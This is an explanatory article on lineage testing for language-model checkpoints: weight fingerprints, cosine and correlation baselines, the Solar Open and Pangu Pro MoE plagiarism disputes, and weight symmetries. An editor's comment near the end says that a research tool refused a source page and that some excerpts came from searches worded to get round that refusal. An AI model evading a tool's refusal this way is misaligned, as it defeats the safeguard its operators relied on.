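# Testing which base model a checkpoint descends from: weight fingerprints, independence tests and behavioural evidence

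## What a checkpoint inherits and what the examiner has to decide

A large language model predicts text using its weights, which are billions of numbers, arranged in matrices, that training adjusts. Nearly all the differences between one model and another lie in these weights. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training. Developers usually make a new model by taking an existing checkpoint, their own or someone else's, and training it further, which makes the new checkpoint a descendant of the old one. Lineage testing means trying to establish this descent from the models themselves instead of relying on the developer's word.

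Developers often don't state which model theirs descends from. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, held about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. A developer may name a model's parent there or leave the field empty, and nobody verifies the entry. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier count in which more than 60% of the site's models documented no parent.

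### From random numbers to a finished model

Before training starts, a program fills the matrices with small random values around zero. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Post-training follows and usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward when its own attempts succeed.

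The Olmo 3 models are a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI released their intermediate checkpoints along with the final ones. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of training that produced Olmo 3 Base: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and question-answering data, and training on 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. The team then post-trained the base into three variants. Think writes out its reasoning; Instruct answers directly; and RL-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning straight from the base.

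In this field, "base model" is a relative term for the checkpoint from which a later round of training started. For example, a model that has just been through supervised fine-tuning is the base model for the reinforcement learning that follows.

### The parts that an examiner compares

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. An embedding matrix below the first layer holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. That row is the token's initial vector, and it is 4,096 numbers long in many models with about 7 billion weights. Each layer revises the vector in turn, and a final matrix converts the result into a score for every possible next token.

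Each layer has two main components. Attention moves information between positions in the text by means of four matrices. The query and key matrices produce vectors whose match determines how strongly one position draws on another, the value matrix produces the content that moves across, and the output matrix maps that content back into the running vector. The feed-forward component works on each position separately. In the gated form that most recent models use, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, write it as

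f(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux))

where x is the incoming vector, G, U and D are the gate, up and down matrices, σ is a simple function that acts on each number separately, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. One row of G, the same row of U and the matching column of D together make up a hidden unit. Llama 3.1-8B, a model from Meta, has 14,336 such units in every layer.

That makes seven large matrices per layer, or 168 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba model with 24 layers. Models also have normalisation scales, short lists of numbers that stretch or shrink each entry of the vector after the model has brought it to a standard size. These scales normally start at one rather than at random values around zero, so those of two unrelated models can look alike from the start.

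### Why descent leaves a trace

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how alike two sets of weights are. Each set is written as one long vector, and the similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

For random vectors the answer is close to zero, and how close depends on how many entries they have. Suppose both vectors have d independent entries with mean zero and variance one. Each product is then as likely to push the sum up as down, so the sum of d products typically strays from zero by about √d, whereas the product of the two lengths is about d. The ratio is 1/√d. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) gives the fuller statement, that for large d the cosine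 follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. With 4,096 entries the scatter is 1/64, or about 0.016. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has nearly 17 million entries, and the same formula gives about 0.0002. (The entries of trained matrices are not truly independent of one another, so the real scatter can be wider.)

Two models trained on the same text from different random starting weights don't drift towards the same weights, at least not entry by entry, because the order of their hidden units is arbitrary. Reordering the units, with their rows and columns kept together, doesn't change the output, and nothing in ordinary training pulls unit 17 of one model towards unit 17 of another. Zhu and colleagues checked this by training two 7-billion-weight models of the same design on the same dataset, with separate random starts and separately shuffled data. They compared the feed-forward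 weights at four points between 100 million and 18 billion tokens and found no sign of a relation at any of them.

A descendant, by contrast, starts with its parent's final weights, and post-training usually changes them only slightly. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared the weights of seven released base models with those of their instruction-tuned versions and found a cosine of at least 0.99 for every pair. If the change is at right angles to the original weights and its norm is r times theirs, the cosine is 1/√(1 + r²), so a cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a change with about 14% of the original weights' norm.

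Reinforcement learning tends to move the weights even less. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports substantially smaller changes from it than from supervised fine-tuning of the same models, and *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of weights did not change at all. Rounding may explain part of this. Released checkpoints usually store each weight to only 8 significant bits, and Altaf found that when fine-tuning runs kept their weights in this format, 77–98% of the weights stayed the same because rounding erased the small updates. The count also depends on the threshold for a change. *What Broke & Why* (2026) used 1% of the standard deviation of the weight's matrix, and found that no weight changed by more than that in two reinforcement learning runs, on models of about 15 and 33 billion weights. The exact count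 hardly matters for lineage, because if no weight moves by more than that 1%, the cosine between the old and new matrices stays above 0.9999.

Longer retraining weakens the trace. Altaf also measured specialist models for mathematics and code, which Alibaba had trained from general Qwen2.5 bases on far more data. Their cosines with those bases fell to between 0.20 and 0.60. By the formula above, a cosine of 0.20 means a change nearly five times as long as the original weights. Even so, 0.20 is about thirteen times the scatter expected by chance for 4,096 entries, and these comparisons use many millions of entries, for which the scatter is smaller still.

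### How two models can be related

"Related" covers several different histories.

| Relation | How it comes about | Common starting weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | A developer trains an existing checkpoint further | Yes |
| Siblings | Developers train one ancestor further in two separate ways | Yes, through the ancestor |
| Merge | Someone averages or otherwise combines the weights of several models | Yes, with each contributor |
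| Partial reuse | A developer copies some layers or hidden units into a new model | Only in the copied parts |
| Distillation | A developer trains one model on another's outputs | No, not by that route |
| Independent training on the same data | Two models start from separate random weights and process the same text | No |

Real models often stand in more than one of these relations. For example, Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct both descend from Olmo 3 Base, and the 32-billion-weight version also has a merge further back in its history, because Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining twice in parallel and merged the results. Merging is routine within a single developer's pipeline, and hobbyists also do it with other people's models.

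Partial reuse is easy to overlook because the two models can have different shapes, which leaves an entry-by-entry cosine over the whole model undefined. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, cutting it from 32 layers to 28 and from 14,336 hidden units per layer to 8,192. StripedHyena-Nous-7B has a different architecture from Mistral-7B, yet Zhu and colleagues found signs that the two share their embeddings and some attention matrices.

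Distillation passes on behaviour but not weights. For example, DeepSeek produced a set of distilled models by training existing Qwen and Llama checkpoints on the outputs of its own model, R1. These models descend from the Qwen and Llama checkpoints, not from R1, however much their answers resemble R1's.

In lineage testing, two models are independent if they were trained from separately drawn random starting weights. Zhu and colleagues formalise this as a testable hypothesis, under which two models count as independent even if both trained on identical data or one learned from the other's outputs. If a developer breached a competitor's terms of use by distilling its model into one with separately drawn starting weights, the new model would correctly pass a perfect test of independence, because the test concerns only the weights.

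A shared brand name also doesn't show whether two models are related by descent. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) sorts pairs of models into "independent-origin", "same-series" and "shared-base", where a series means models of different sizes with a common design and training pipeline, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The developer may have trained two members of a series from separate random initialisations, or made the smaller one by pruning the larger, as Meta did.

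### Three questions, in order

An examiner with two checkpoints first asks whether they are related, because if they are independent there is no descent to investigate. Most published methods test only whether two checkpoints are related.

If two models are related, the examiner has to work out which came first. Cosine similarity can't show this because it is the same in either order. A high value fits equally well whether either model is the parent of the other or the two are siblings. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own tests. To settle the direction, the examiner needs further evidence that is not symmetric, or a third checkpoint to compare with both.

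The remaining question is whether the developer's declared history is complete. A model may descend from its declared base and still have an undeclared checkpoint in between, or a second parent that entered through a merge, so confirming the base does not confirm the whole history. A mismatch also does not have to mean dishonesty. Altaf compared the supervised fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, with the main release of its base and got a cosine of 0.00 across all 112 matrices. The right ancestor was the final checkpoint of a midtraining run, which was public in another branch of the same repository and gave a cosine of 0.995. Altaf did not learn from the institute how this happened. An examiner who checked only the main release would have correctly reported that the fine-tuned model did not descend from that file, but readers would probably have drawn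 a much worse conclusion than the facts justified.

### What the examiner can see

How fully an examiner can answer these questions depends on what they can access. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the customary terms: white-box access to the full weights, grey-box access to limited internal information, and black-box access to queries and answers alone.

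An examiner who has the checkpoint's weights can compare matrices directly and can also run the model to record its activations, the intermediate vectors it computes. A direct comparison also needs the suspected ancestor's weights, which is a serious obstacle when either model is private. The comparison can use only part of the file. For example, Bin Adil and Aamir sample 100–300 megabytes of a model that occupies about 15 gigabytes.

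Some services withhold the weights but return the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens. These probabilities contain much more information than the one token the service prints. *FLIPS* (2026) describes methods based on them as potentially powerful, but useless to an examiner who receives only text.

Text alone is the weakest evidence. Answers vary from one request to the next because the service picks tokens partly at random, and *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) attributes the lower reliability of black-box methods to this variation. Hidden instructions and content filters also affect the answers. More careful sampling would reduce some of the noise, but the more serious problem is that behaviour reflects training data as well as descent. *TokenPrint* (2026) compared models by the tokens they favoured on 250 fixed knowledge questions. Independently trained models with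 identical data had an average similarity score of 0.48, higher than the 0.39 for fine-tunes of a shared base. Correcting for differences in vocabulary narrowed the gap to 0.35 against 0.33 but did not reverse it.

### Fingerprints and watermarks

Nobody planted the evidence described so far on purpose. Liu and colleagues reserve the word "fingerprint" for this kind of evidence, a characteristic that a model already has and that an examiner finds by comparing the model with others. A watermark is a signal that someone plants deliberately and later checks with a secret key. For example, a developer might train the model to give an odd fixed answer to a secret phrase.

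Not all papers follow this usage. A well-known technique for planting secret phrases is called "instructional fingerprinting", and *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) calls planted marks "invasive" fingerprints and those that arise by themselves "intrinsic" ones. A reader who sees a claim that a fingerprint survives fine-tuning should check whether the fingerprint was planted or intrinsic.

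A watermark helps only if the developer planted it before release, which rules it out for most checkpoints already in circulation, while an examiner can look for a fingerprint in any model. But a fingerprint match is a matter of probability, with no key to confirm it. Watermarks can also mislead about descent. Some developers watermark the text a model produces rather than the model itself. Liu and colleagues cite work in which a student model trained on its teacher's watermarked text learned to reproduce the watermark, even though it inherited none of the teacher's weights.

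## First comparisons of two checkpoints, and how they have misled

An examiner who has the weights of both models usually starts with the quickest checks, which take minutes and settle many ordinary cases, such as a renamed copy or a fine-tune whose developer never tried to hide its origin. These checks can also be badly misleading. Two public accusations, against Huawei in 2025 and against the Korean company Upstage in 2026, rested on high similarity figures that were impossible to interpret without knowing how unrelated models score.

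### Shapes, tokenizer and exact matches

A model's configuration file lists its number of layers, the length of its vectors, its number of hidden units and the size of its vocabulary. The weight files contain much of the same information. In safetensors, a common format on Hugging Face, each file begins with a header that lists the name, shape and number format of every tensor (any matrix or vector of weights). An examiner can download the header alone, which is kilobytes in size, while the weights are gigabytes. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, starts by doing this.

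Different shapes rule out an ordinary fine-tune, because post-training normally doesn't change them. A model with different shapes can still be a descendant, though. SOLAR-10.7B, an earlier Upstage model, came from a 32-layer model that the company expanded to 48 layers. Although this origin is documented, modelDNA returned "no match" and reported the difference in layer counts. Bin Adil and Aamir chose this behaviour because comparing layers that don't correspond would produce a low score, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence of independence.

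Matching shapes are only weak evidence that one checkpoint descends from another, because developers often copy each other's designs. In November 2023 a developer pointed out that Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, had the same architecture as Meta's Llama, with two tensors renamed. Some commentators concluded that 01.AI had taken Llama's weights. The company answered that it had trained its own from scratch, and it restored the usual tensor names. Neither the architecture nor the renaming could show who was right, because neither determines the values of the weights.

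Comparing the weight values is more informative. Chen and colleagues compared Yi-6B, a smaller model in the same series, with Llama-2-7B. Two methods that work directly on the weight matrices gave scores of 0.007 and 0.066, whereas every known fine-tune in the study scored at least 0.996 on both. This shows how different the weights of two models with a similar design can be, although it isn't a test of Yi-34B. Bin Adil and Aamir keep OpenLLaMA in their reference database because it has Llama's shapes but its developers trained it independently. A method that matches it to Llama is therefore detecting the shared design.

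The next thing to compare is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, together with its vocabulary. An examiner can compare two tokenizers by computing a hash of each, a short code that is the same for identical files and almost certainly different otherwise. An identical tokenizer proves little, because a developer can adopt one without using the weights of the model it came from. A different tokenizer counts somewhat against descent, since a developer who swaps tokenizers has to rebuild at least part of the embedding matrix, but the developer can do that and keep all the other matrices. If the two vocabularies overlap, the examiner can still compare the embedding rows of the tokens they share, as *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does at the start of its method.

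Then the examiner looks for exact matches. If whole tensors are identical, someone copied them. The share of identical entries within a tensor is also useful, but it has a baseline above zero. With 8 significant bits per weight, there are just 128 possible values between any number and its double, so unrelated weights sometimes land on the same value. For two independent matrices whose entries follow the same normal distribution, a short calculation gives a match rate of about 0.09%, or one entry in 1,100. Reinforcement learning often leaves most weights unchanged, so a true descendant may exceed this baseline several hundred times over. (The calculation doesn't cover normalisation scales, many of which can coincide because they stay close to their common starting value.)

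A lack of exact matches is weaker evidence, because converting a model to another number format changes most of the stored values without any training. Bin Adil and Aamir report the opposite mistake, in which modelDNA labelled a fine-tune as a converted copy. It correctly identified Llama-2-7b as the parent of Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, but the two models use different 16-bit formats, and fine-tuning had changed the weights so little that their cosine similarity was 0.9998.

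### Similarity of matching matrices

If the shapes agree but the weights are not identical, the examiner computes the cosine similarity between each matrix in one model and the corresponding matrix in the other. The examiner has to pair the tensors by role, such as "query matrix of layer 5", because pairing by name fails if tensors have been renamed, as Yi's were.

A sample of the entries is enough to compare two matrices. modelDNA reads about half a million entries from each matrix, in 32 blocks of 16,384 neighbouring entries. It picks the positions with a fixed pseudo-random rule that depends on the matrix's role, layer and size, so it reads the same positions in two models with the same shapes. For independent entries, the chance scatter of a cosine over half a million numbers is about 0.0014, far smaller than any difference that matters here.

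Bin Adil and Aamir tried this on a copy of Mistral-7B-v0.1 that someone had compressed to roughly 4 bits per weight. Its cosine was 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. The software that converts Llama-type models to the compressed format also reorders the rows of the query and key matrices, so modelDNA reverses the reordering before it compares anything. Without that step, those matrices could look unrelated to the originals even in a copy that nobody had tried to disguise.

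The Mistral result is easy to interpret because it includes comparisons with both a model known to be related and one known to be unrelated. For large weight matrices, the unrelated model is hardly needed, since theory already predicts its score. Other parts of a model and other statistics have no such baseline, so an examiner has to measure the scores of control pairs, whose relationship is already known.

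### Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air

At the start of January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the Korean company Sionic AI, published an analysis of Upstage's new model, Solar Open 100B. KoreaTechDesk reported that Ko had compared the model's normalisation scales with those of GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and found a cosine similarity of 96.8%. Ko suggested that Upstage might have fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air instead of training its own model. The charge was serious because Solar Open was competing in a government programme for domestic models, whose rules exclude any model that reuses pretrained weights.

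The models' similar configurations explain some of the resemblance. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer has many feed-forward components, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 102.6 billion weights in 48 layers. In each layer the router selects 8 of 128 experts, and one more expert processes every token. The company says it kept these settings close to two proven designs, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Zhipu's GLM-4.5, the larger relative of the model in the accusation.

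The two models also differ in that GLM-4.5's first layers have no experts, while every layer of Solar Open has them. Upstage built its own tokenizer for Solar Open, with 196,608 tokens and extra weight on Korean text. These differences don't rule out descent from GLM, but a developer starting from GLM would have had to do more than fine-tune it.

That leaves the 0.968. For two large weight matrices it would be overwhelming evidence of a relationship. For normalisation scales it is nearly worthless, because these numbers start at one and are mostly positive after training. Two vectors of positive numbers point in roughly the same direction whatever the details. Take two very short ones:

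a = (1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0)

b = (1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 0.9)

The entries that stand out in a are ordinary in b, and vice versa, so the two patterns have nothing in common. Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 1.1 + 0.9 + 1.1 + 0.9 = 4.0. Each vector has a squared length of 1.21 + 0.81 + 1 + 1 = 4.02, so the product of the lengths is also 4.02. The cosine is 4.0/4.02, or 0.995.

Subtracting each vector's mean before computing the cosine fixes this. The result is the Pearson correlation, also called the centred correlation. Both means here are 1, so the vectors become (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.1, −0.1). Every product of matching entries is now zero, and so is the correlation.

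If further training turns a into c = (1.11, 0.89, 1.01, 0.99), the cosine of a and c is 0.99995 and their correlation is 0.996. The descendant's cosine with a is therefore only 0.005 higher than the unrelated vector's, but its correlation with a is higher by almost 1.

The same reasoning gives a baseline for longer vectors. Suppose that two unrelated models have scales with mean m and standard deviation s. Over d entries, the sum of the products comes to about dm², and the product of the lengths to about d(m² + s²). The expected cosine is therefore

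1 / (1 + (s/m)²)

This equals 0.968 when s is about 18% of m. So two unrelated models whose scales typically vary by about 18% around their average would produce the figure that Ko reported, and models with less variation would score higher.

Upstage made much the same objection. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, said at a public session on January 2 that these parameters are naturally similar across transformers, and compared the accusation to calling one English dictionary a copy of another because both use the same alphabet. The analogy explains well why the cosine is high, but it goes a little too far. Normalisation scales do carry information about descent in how individual entries depart from the average, though the raw cosine obscures it.

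According to KoreaTechDesk, Upstage also computed Pearson correlations between the two models and found no shared pattern. This is much better evidence than the cosine, because a lightly fine-tuned copy of GLM would have shown a high correlation. Upstage was examining its own model, but it released the weights, so others can repeat the calculation. Computing the correlation separately for each layer is more reliable. If the scales of both models tend to grow with depth, joining all the layers into one vector reintroduces this shared trend and raises the correlation of unrelated models.

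KoreaTechDesk wrote that only 0.0004% of Solar Open's parameters matched the Chinese model's, making 99.9996% of the model unique. For a count of identical entries, 0.0004% is implausibly low, because about 0.09% of stored 16-bit weights should match by chance alone. If each of the 48 layers has the usual two sets of normalisation scales with 4,096 entries each, the model has 393,216 such scales, or about 0.0004% of its 102.6 billion parameters. The figure is probably the share of parameters the accusation covered, which was later mistaken for the share that matched.

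Lim Sung-bin, a statistician at Korea University, said that cosine similarity alone could not establish plagiarism and called for tests of variance and distribution. Upstage also showed its training logs, and the Korean science ministry arranged a further review, but that is evidence about how the company trained the model rather than a comparison of weights. The reported cosine gave no good reason to suspect descent, but it doesn't prove independence either. The attention and expert matrices hold nearly all of the model's parameters, and a cosine of those would be a far stronger test than any comparison of the normalisation scales.

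### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

The dispute over Huawei's model is harder to judge, because the accusers used a more sensible statistic and supplied controls. Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, another mixture-of-experts model, on June 30, 2025. Within days, an anonymous group calling itself the Honest AGI Community posted an analysis on GitHub. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, argued that Huawei had made the model by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling means turning an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, typically by copying its feed-forward matrices to make the experts, and then training it further.

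Their fingerprint is simply the standard deviation of the entries in each layer's query, key, value and output attention matrices. A model with 48 layers yields four lists of 48 numbers, one for each type of matrix. They rescale each list to have mean zero and standard deviation one, then compute the Pearson correlation between the matching lists of two models. The rescaling makes the plotted curves easier to compare but has no effect on the result, since shifting or rescaling a list this way doesn't change its Pearson correlation with another. If one model has more layers than the other, they stretch the shorter list by interpolation.

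Reordering a matrix's rows or columns doesn't change the standard deviation of its entries, so the fingerprint still works after a reordering that would ruin an entry-by-entry cosine. It also allows comparisons between models of different shapes. Yoon and colleagues left feed-forward matrices out of the main test because upcycling can alter them directly, and they avoided normalisation scales and other short vectors because a developer can easily manipulate those.

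Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had correlations of 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for the key, 0.939 for the value and 0.973 for the output matrices, an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most other pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The group also examined several known descendants, whose curves nearly matched their parents'. The closest parallel to Pangu was Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller Qwen model and whose curves were still strongly similar to that model's. The feed-forward curves of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also resembled each other. Pangu has a different tokenizer, and the group guessed that Huawei had given new random embeddings to the tokens that didn't match.

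Huawei denied the accusation. Its Noah's Ark Lab said it had developed the model in-house and trained it from scratch on Huawei's Ascend hardware, without continuing the training of anyone else's model, The Decoder reported. The lab did acknowledge using open-source code from other projects, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, which dates the statement to July 5. A lab can reuse code without reusing weights, so this acknowledgement is compatible with the denial. The original analysis soon disappeared from GitHub. zhangxinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost that commenters on Chinese forums objected that the standard deviation of a model's parameters was not enough to establish similarity.

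The objection has some force even without tests on more models. The fingerprint reduces each large attention matrix, with its millions of entries, to a single number, leaving a curve with a few dozen points. Neighbouring points tend to be close together because the layers they come from are alike. Any two curves that rise steadily from the first layer to the last will correlate strongly, whatever the origin of the models. Yoon and colleagues calculated p-values for their correlations, but the usual formula assumes that the layers are independent observations and gives the probability of such a correlation if the true value were zero. They report that typical pairs score between 0.3 and 0.7, so zero is the wrong comparison.

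The range of controls was also narrow. Most of the models in the study were Qwen models, and nearly all the rest were Llama models or a mixture-of-experts model from the Allen Institute. For the feed-forward curves, the group illustrated normal variation with a single pair, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2-57B-A14B. One pair is weak support for its claim that such a match between independently developed models would be extremely unlikely.

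### How unrelated models score on the same fingerprint

Zeng and colleagues, whose own method did well on a large set of related and independent pairs, warned that fingerprints based on standard deviations might produce false positives. Chen and colleagues then computed Yoon and colleagues' fingerprint for 27 pairs of independent models, and five pairs scored above 0.927. The table compares some of their results with the Pangu figure.

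| Pair | Relationship | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version | Parent and child | 0.999 |
| Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B | Same series, different sizes | 0.984 |
| Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B | Independent | 0.956 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Independent | 0.952 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Independent | 0.931 |
| Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B (Yoon and colleagues) | Disputed | 0.927 |
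| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B | Independent | 0.745 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-7B | Independent | 0.482 |

Known descendants all scored 0.997 or more. A threshold of 0.99 would therefore separate them from everything else in the study, but it would classify Pangu as unrelated. A threshold low enough to classify Pangu as a descendant would also misclassify five pairs of unrelated models. At first sight, these results refute the accusation against Pangu.

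However, the two studies may not have measured the same thing. The figures in Chen and colleagues' paper show scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the scores in their table were also rescaled, from correlations between −1 and 1, then 0.956 would correspond to a correlation of only 0.91, and no independent pair would reach 0.927. Such rescaling seems unlikely, because another column of the table contains negative numbers, but the paper doesn't rule it out.

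A more awkward discrepancy is that DeepSeek-LLM-7B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 score 0.928 on the older fingerprint but 0.170 on Trace, the fingerprint that Chen and colleagues propose. Trace uses the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. When the entries average about zero, this is the standard deviation multiplied by a constant, which doesn't affect correlations. The two fingerprints should therefore agree almost exactly on the four attention matrices, and the only real difference is that Trace also averages in the three feed-forward matrices. If both scores are plain averages over matrix types, the correlations for the feed-forward matrices would have to average about −0.84, which is hard to believe. Perhaps Chen and colleagues pooled the four attention matrices into one list when they reimplemented the older method. If query matrices differ from value matrices in much the same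 way in every model, pooling would raise the score of any pair.

The Trace scores give the accusation more support. Independent pairs average 0.311 on Trace and none scores above 0.622, which is similar to the background that Yoon and colleagues reported. A score of 0.927 is unusually high against that background.

Even so, this doesn't show that Pangu inherited Qwen's weights. Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B, two models from the same research series, score 0.930 on Trace. The method of Zeng and colleagues gives the same pair 0.0045, which is as low as its scores for independent models. The curve of standard deviations probably reflects how a team trained its model (the design, the initial scale of the weights, the learning rate and so on) as well as which weights it started from. Two models that share a recipe could then have almost the same curve without sharing any weights. It isn't known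 whether Huawei's recipe was close enough to Alibaba's to produce 0.927, though this would be somewhat more plausible if both teams used the same open-source code.

A score below 0.99 would not clear Huawei either. The descendants in Chen and colleagues' study had gone through ordinary post-training, whereas Huawei says it trained Pangu on about 13 trillion tokens. Nobody should expect a model to keep a correlation of 0.997 with its ancestor after that much further training. The useful control would be a known upcycled model trained for similarly long after upcycling, but the nearest example, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, is only one model.

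So the public evidence doesn't settle whether Pangu descends from Qwen2.5-14B. The correlation was a fair reason to look more closely, but a poor basis for the paper's language about plagiarism and fabricated reports. Because both models are public, an examiner could run a better test by comparing the attention matrices themselves, allowing for reordering. Alibaba's heavily retrained mathematics models still had cosine similarities with their Qwen2.5 bases well above chance. A similar result for Pangu would be very hard to explain by a shared recipe. A value near zero would count strongly against the accusation, although it might not be conclusive after trillions of tokens of training.

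### Choosing the controls

In the Pangu affair, people argued for days over a score of 0.927 with nothing to compare it to. Because of this, Bin Adil and Aamir made modelDNA print the scores of unrelated pairs beside every score it reports.

The choice of pairs for that background matters as much as having one, because a similarity score is evidence of descent only if known descendants reach it and comparable independent models do not. The independent controls should match the suspect pair in design, size and, if possible, training recipe. If the control pair is Qwen and Gemma, almost any other pair will look suspicious. The known descendants should have had about as much further training as the suspect is alleged to have had, since a light fine-tune doesn't show how much similarity survives trillions of tokens of training. The examiner also has to compute every score with the same code,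 or small differences in method can look like differences between models.

<!-- Note to the editor: Sionic AI's re-analysis (raw cosine, centred correlation, INTELLECT-3 and Phi controls) is left out. The research tool refused that page and said to go on without it, and some of the excerpts came from searches worded to get round the refusal. The Yi-34B account rests on general knowledge, as no source page covers it. -->

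## Fingerprints that survive rearranged weights

Comparing two models entry by entry works only if each weight has stayed in the same position. Ordinary training changes the weights' values but not their positions. However, some conversion software reorders the rows of the query and key matrices, as the Mistral example showed, and pruning removes some hidden units and shifts the remaining ones to fill the gaps. A developer could also reorder weights to hide a model's origin.

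In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) took fine-tuned versions of four models with 7 or 8 billion weights and shuffled the hidden units in their feed-forward components. The shuffled models computed the same outputs as before, but their cosine similarity with the base model fell by between 0.93 and 0.99, to almost zero.

Test designers can get around this either by computing a quantity that the rearrangement doesn't affect or by working out the rearrangement and undoing it before comparing the models.

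### Changes that leave the outputs alone

A change to the weights that keeps the outputs the same is called a symmetry, and a quantity that the change doesn't affect is an invariant. Reordering hidden units is the simplest symmetry. The gated feed-forward component also has a rescaling symmetry. If a hidden unit's row of the up matrix U doubles and its column of the down matrix D halves, the unit's contribution stays the same. It also stays the same if both are multiplied by −1. The unit's row of the gate matrix G can't be rescaled this way, because its result passes through the function σ, and doubling the input of σ doesn't double its output.

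Attention weights can be changed in more ways without affecting the result. Attention runs as several parallel "heads", each with its own slice of the query, key, value and output matrices. Within a head, the value matrix V and the output matrix O affect the result only through their product OV, so replacing V with CV and O with OC⁻¹, for any invertible matrix C, leaves the result unchanged. The query and key matrices have a similar symmetry.

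The remaining symmetries concern the embedding dimensions, which are the positions in the vector that every layer takes as input and updates. A change to these dimensions has to be carried through the whole model. Zeng and colleagues, in their paper on the weight-matrix fingerprint AWM, prove that three such changes can pass through the normalisation step used in most current models if the normalisation scales are adjusted to match: reordering the dimensions, flipping the signs of some of them, and multiplying all of them by one constant.

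A general rotation, which mixes the dimensions, normally fails because normalisation multiplies each dimension by its own scale. Thakur and Khoury note that this obstacle disappears if all the scales are equal. An examiner can check the scales in seconds and, if they are equal, should be wary of relying on AWM or on Thakur and Khoury's own method.

### A rotation that cancels

The query–key symmetry is short enough to derive in full. Let x and y be the vectors at two positions in the text. The head computes a query Qx and a key Ky, and their dot product determines how strongly the first position draws on the second:

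(Qx)ᵀ(Ky) = xᵀQᵀKy

The raised T means that rows and columns swap places. Now let R be a rotation. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, which in matrix terms means that RᵀR is the identity matrix I. Replacing Q with RQ and K with RK gives

(RQx)ᵀ(RKy) = xᵀQᵀRᵀRKy = xᵀQᵀKy

The query and key matrices have both changed, but their product QᵀK has not, so the dot product is the same for every x and y and the head behaves as before.

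A small example shows how badly this can mislead a cosine. With semicolons separating the rows, take

Q = (2, 0; 0, 1), K = (1, 0; 0, 3), R = (0, −1; 1, 0)

Then RQ = (0, −1; 2, 0) and RK = (0, −3; 1, 0). RQ has a zero wherever Q has a non-zero entry, so the cosine between Q and RQ is 0, the value expected of independent models. But QᵀK and (RQ)ᵀ(RK) both equal (2, 0; 0, 3).

Most current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the position in the text. An arbitrary R would interfere with these rotations, but one that only rotates each pair within its own plane does not, because rotations in the same plane give the same result in either order. RoPE therefore allows fewer choices of R, but these still cancel in the same way.

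The singular values of a matrix are another invariant. They measure how much the matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. Any matrix M can be written as AΣBᵀ, where the columns of A and B are perpendicular and have length one, and Σ has the singular values on its diagonal. After a rotation,

RM = (RA)ΣBᵀ

The columns of RA are still perpendicular and of length one, since (RA)ᵀ(RA) = AᵀRᵀRA = AᵀA = I. So this is a valid factorisation of RM, with the same Σ. In the example, Q and RQ both have singular values 2 and 1. The argument also covers reordering and sign flips, because their matrices also satisfy RᵀR = I. It doesn't cover the arbitrary matrix C between value and output, which can change the singular values of V and of O, but not those of their product OV.

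A good fingerprint must be invariant under all of these symmetries, differ between independent models, and survive further training. The number of layers is invariant, but it provides almost no evidence of descent because independent models often have the same number.

### HuRef and its matrix products

*HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier method from the lead author of AWM, began with the cosine similarity between all the weights of two models, which distinguished fine-tunes of Meta's LLaMA-7B from independent models. When the team added a training penalty for similarity to the base, the model's performance deteriorated quickly as the cosine fell. But reordering weights lowers the cosine without hurting performance, so the team looked for quantities that reordering leaves unchanged.

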